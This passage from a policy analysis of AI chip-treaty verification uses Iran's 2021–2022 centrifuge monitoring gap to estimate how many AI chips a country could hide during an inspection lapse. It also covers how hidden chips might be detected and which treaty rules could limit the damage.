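Suppose that governments had solved these problems and inspectors kept a reliable inventory of AI chips. A hypothetical country has 500,000 declared chips, which inspectors have verified, and receives 50,000 more every month. Monitoring then stops for five months, about as long as Iran's centrifuge workshops had gone without cameras by November 2022. The inspectors then return, which has not happened in Iran. To keep the arithmetic simple, every chip is as powerful as one H100.

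### A country that buys chips and a country that builds them

If the country buys all its chips abroad, the sellers' records survive the gap because the country never held them. Those records show 250,000 chips delivered, so the country should now have 750,000, and the inspectors know every serial number. They can test that total by checking a random sample of the serial numbers instead of counting every chip. If 1,200 chips were missing, a sample of about 1,900 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

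About 1,200 chips would break in five months at the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite. A country could keep that many working chips while claiming they had broken and been thrown away. As a remedy, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) treats a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, so the country would have to keep its broken chips and show them to inspectors.

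Sellers' records are less helpful with smuggled chips. If a reseller in another country sends 5,000 chips across the border, the records still show them as delivered to the reseller's country. Inspectors in that country would find them missing, unless monitoring there had lapsed too.

If the country builds its own chips, no foreign seller has a delivery list. Inspectors estimate from what they saw before the gap that its factories could make at most 70,000 chips a month, or 350,000 in five months. The country declares 250,000 and shows the inspectors 750,000 chips, minus the broken ones. The formula used for Iran's rotors then gives the largest number of chips that could be missing.

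| | Buys abroad | Builds its own |
|---|---|---|
| Verified stock before the gap | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Declared additions in five months | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Largest possible additions | 250,000 | 350,000 |
| Failures that no inspector confirmed | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Largest possible shortfall | 1,200 | 101,200 |
| Operations the missing chips could perform in 100 days | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^26 |

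The last row again assumes that the chips run at a third of their peak speed. At that rate, 1,200 chips would pass the lowest proposed ceiling on a training run, 10^24 operations, in about a month. Even 100,000 chips would need almost a year to reach the highest proposed ceiling, 10^27. A five-month interruption could therefore make an agreement with a low ceiling unenforceable but do little harm to one with a high ceiling.

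Even a perfect count would not show what the declared chips had done during the gap. In five months the original 500,000 chips could perform about 2.2 × 10^27 operations, more than twice the highest ceiling, and any model trained on them would be a file that the country could easily copy and hide. Until June 2025, the IAEA could at least weigh the uranium that Iran's declared centrifuges had enriched. To show good faith, a country could take some chips out of service during the gap. Scher and Thiergart note that it could easily demonstrate this, for example by stacking the chips on a table instead of in server racks.

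### How a chip gap ages

A hidden rotor stays useful because the amount of enrichment needed for a bomb does not change, but chips go out of date. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) assumes that AI chips last around three years, or that users move to a new generation every two. On the three-year schedule, all 100,000 hidden chips would be out of use three years after the gap, even if inspectors never found one.

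But owners usually retire chips because better ones are available. At a failure rate of 0.45 per cent a year, 98,700 of the 100,000 would still work after three years, and a country with a secret project might have good reason to keep them running.

The table shows two other ways the gap would change over time. The third column is for a country whose total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in world sales. The fourth is for a case in which governments start with a ceiling of 10^27 operations and cut it by two-thirds each year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls at that rate.

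| Years after the gap | Hidden chips still working | Share of the country's computing power | Days the hidden chips need to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 12% | 350 |
| 1 | 99,600 | 4.7% | 120 |
| 2 | 99,100 | 1.9% | 40 |
| 3 | 98,700 | 0.8% | 13 |

Whether a chip gap becomes less serious faster than a rotor gap therefore depends on what governments fear. If they fear that a rival will secretly pull ahead of everyone else, the gap soon matters less, because within three years the hidden chips are a tiny part of the total. If they want to stop anyone from reaching a particular level of capability, the gap gets worse, because the same chips can reach it sooner each year. Scher and colleagues take the second view, arguing that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. That view is more convincing for a treaty like theirs, which is meant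 to prevent one kind of AI from being built anywhere.

They would also ban research that reduces the operations needed for training, which would slow the change in the last column. But a ban might not hold, and progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

A cap on chip production would keep the hidden share near 12 per cent for years. But if a war destroyed the declared data centres, the hidden chips could be most of what the country had left, much as any hidden centrifuges in Iran became far more important after June 2025.

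### Evidence that could fill the gap

With a registry, inspectors should have to search for hidden chips only once, but an interruption would force them to search again. They would have some evidence that the IAEA lacked in Iran, because other people keep many of the relevant records.

Suppliers' records could help even if a country builds its own chips, as long as it imports parts. Suppose each chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and foreign makers delivered 2.2 million stacks during the gap. The country could then have finished no more than 275,000 chips, and the largest possible shortfall would drop from about 100,000 to 25,000. That maximum would be higher if the country had stockpiled memory beforehand. Baker and colleagues add that data centres contain many other specialised components, so records from the suppliers of those components could also point to a hidden site.

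For imported chips, inspectors could compare sales records with air waybills, carriers' tracking data and warehouse logs. Avellar and Grunewald warn that companies can forge documents or hide behind obscure corporate structures. They think documents alone would work only against actors of low to moderate sophistication, which would not include a government determined to hide chips.

Electricity records are harder to avoid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 70 megawatts, or around 150 with servers and networking. A utility's meter readings from the five months would show such a load. South Africa's old electricity records helped inspectors check its enrichment plant in the same way. Inspectors would look for high consumption that barely changes between day and night, but cryptocurrency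 mines have the same pattern, and American officials have identified 137 of them in the United States. Inspectors would also need the utility to cooperate, and in many countries the government owns it.

A country could instead divide the chips among 100 sites of 1,000 each. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide are at least that large, so each site would be easy to miss. Training one model across so many sites is difficult, though Baker and colleagues point to its growing success. Chips stored in a warehouse use no electricity.

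Satellite images from the five months would also survive, and the country could not alter them. Inspectors could use them to check whether anyone had built a large data centre during the interruption, though a small or well-hidden site could again escape notice. Teague and colleagues examined whether a country could hide a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They concluded that only a wealthy state could, at great cost, and that an underground site or one disguised as a factory was more likely.

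People who work at a large hidden site might reveal it sooner than satellites would. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half-hour. It would need a steady supply of spare parts and, unlike a store of unused centrifuge rotors, technicians, any of whom could talk to inspectors.

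Identification built into the chips would help most with chips already on the list. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that location checks would cost under $1 million for the software in the chips and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers to query them. If the checks kept running while inspectors were away, they would show which declared chips had stopped responding. They would not cover hidden chips that were never on the list.

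Chips could also be built to stop working without regular permission. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests periodic authorisation, which would make stolen or smuggled chips less useful in the long run. If permission lasted 90 days and the issuer refused to renew it during a gap, every chip that depended on it would stop within that time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the same argument about diverted chips, but cautions that such features take time to develop and build in. The longer a chip stays in use, the more time its owner has to defeat the lock. The lock would also be least useful where the gap is largest, because a country that builds its own chips could issue its own permissions.

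### Rules suggested by the Iranian case

An agreement could limit both the length of a gap and the damage it does. The table lists rules that would have helped in Iran and marks whether each comes from the literature on AI agreements or is an inference from the Iranian case.

| Rule | What happened in Iran | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| No production until the cameras run | Officials reported that Karaj resumed work without them | Scher and colleagues |
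| Recordings leave the site as the cameras make them | Iran has held all recordings since February 2021 | Avellar and Grunewald, for video inspections |
| Both sides hold copies | A storage medium from Karaj went missing | Inference |
| Recovery procedure agreed beforehand | The IAEA set out its plan three months after the cameras came down | Inference |
| Set consequences for a gap | Grossi's deadline passed without effect | Partly Scher and colleagues; the time limits are an inference |
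| Monitoring under a binding treaty | Iran called the cameras voluntary | Scher and colleagues |

Stopping production would be the most expensive rule. At Karaj the IAEA could only ask for a halt. Scher and colleagues would keep an untracked chip factory shut until their treaty's technical body was satisfied with the monitoring. They put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so in the example a month's halt would hold up chips worth about $1.6 billion. By comparison, the IAEA estimated in November 2022 that all its work on the JCPOA and Additional Protocol in Iran cost €9.8 million a year. Keeping spare cameras at every factory would be a cheap way to guard against a halt.

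Halting chip production while the cameras are out is feasible. When Iran moved production out of Karaj in January 2022, IAEA inspectors sealed the machines before removing the cameras, and work there stopped. The stronger objection to a halt is that a saboteur could shut down a rival's chip industry by destroying the cameras. Inspectors could reduce that risk by checking shipments at the factory gate until the cameras were back. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, large vehicles leaving certain missile plants. Chips are much smaller than missiles, so inspectors would have to search every van.

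Iran could not have withheld recordings that had already left the country. For remote inspections of exported chips, Avellar and Grunewald propose encrypted live video that the auditor controls, from cameras that prove their identity electronically and are in view of one another. They warn that an owner might substitute AI-generated video, and suggest adding laser scanners so that the owner would have to fool several systems at once. Most data centres already have security cameras, as Baker and colleagues note, so the extra intrusion there would be modest.

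Governments would worry more about secrets in military data centres and chip factories. Scher and colleagues would allow sensitive sites to use more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors. They also cite START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share almost all the data transmitted from their missile tests.

A government might also fear that monitoring would help an attacker, as Iran claimed after Karaj. An inventory of AI chips would show an attacker which sites to bomb. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips at known sites, because governments could more easily disable them if a country broke the treaty. Teague and colleagues add that even without a treaty, deterrence depends on being able to locate a rival's computing power. The fear is therefore reasonable, though the largest data centres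 are already hard to hide, and START I included a classified exchange of the locations of strategic weapons.

An attacker could learn more from a live picture than from an address, since the picture might show when a hall was empty or where the guards stood. One compromise, inferred from the Iranian dispute, would be to send encrypted recordings abroad at once and have a third party hold the key for two weeks before releasing it. The country could no longer hold back the evidence, and an attacker who broke into the inspectors' computers could view only pictures at least two weeks old. But inspectors would learn of a violation two weeks late, and both sides would have to agree on who holds the key.

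If each side had a copy, neither could lose or change the record alone. The monitored country could also use its copy to defend itself against a false accusation. A cheaper option would be to send out only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from each recording that stops matching if the recording is altered. Inspectors could use it to confirm years later that a stored recording was genuine. But a fingerprint cannot replace a lost recording, so it would not have helped with the one missing from Karaj.

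The parties could also agree in advance how to rebuild the count. Unlike the IAEA's plan for Iran, which left the records and the timetable open, a chip agreement could specify which records factories must keep and for how long, and how soon after a gap inspectors must be able to recount the stock. Above all, inspectors should measure each factory's maximum output while the cameras are still running. In the example, an error of 10,000 chips a month in that figure would change the largest possible shortfall by 50,000.

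Chip companies would object that production records show how many of their chips fail, which they would not want competitors to know. A known recovery procedure might also tempt a government to plan a gap in monitoring and expect to repair it later. The parties could discourage this by making recovery more burdensome than monitoring, with more inspectors on site for a year or two afterwards.

The procedure would need a time limit, which inspectors could calculate as Grossi did in June 2022. In the example, the factories could make 20,000 more chips a month than the country declares. About 350 chips running for 100 days would exceed a ceiling of 10^24 operations, and the factories could make that many undeclared chips in about half a day, so that would be the limit. The limit would be five days for a ceiling of 10^25, which one of the eight proposals suggests, and about 17 months for 10^27.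 No government could promise to repair every fault within half a day, so an agreement with the lowest ceiling would need to halt production or have a second monitoring system that took over at once.

Grossi's limit of three to four weeks had no legal force, and nothing followed when it expired. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, AI hardware must be switched off when inspectors cannot get enough assurance about its use. Foreign sellers could suspend deliveries when a gap passed the limit, but that would put pressure only on a country that buys its chips, not on one that makes them. The United States and China would run the treaty's council by consensus, so either could block any penalty that needed the council's approval. A halt that began automatically and ended only when inspectors were satisfied would be harder to block.

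An automatic penalty for a gap in the count could punish a country for an accident or for someone else's attack. The parties could excuse a gap if the country let inspectors see the damage within a few days, unlike at Karaj, where inspectors had to wait 73 days.

These rules would all be weak if the monitoring depended on a separate bargain. In September 2022 Iran still tied the return of the cameras to a revived nuclear deal and an end to American sanctions, according to Dawn's *Iran terms UN N-watchdog's report 'baseless'*. Scher and colleagues would have the treaty itself require monitoring of chips and chip factories. Such a treaty would take longer to negotiate, and they wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept it. They therefore suggest starting with smaller transparency measures, but those first arrangements could be as easy to cancel as Iran's.

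A binding treaty would not physically keep the cameras in place. North Korea announced it would leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty when inspectors pressed it, and Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 although Grossi insisted it had no right to. But if Iran's safeguards agreement had covered centrifuge parts, the IAEA's board could have found Iran in breach in 2021 for withholding its rotor figures.
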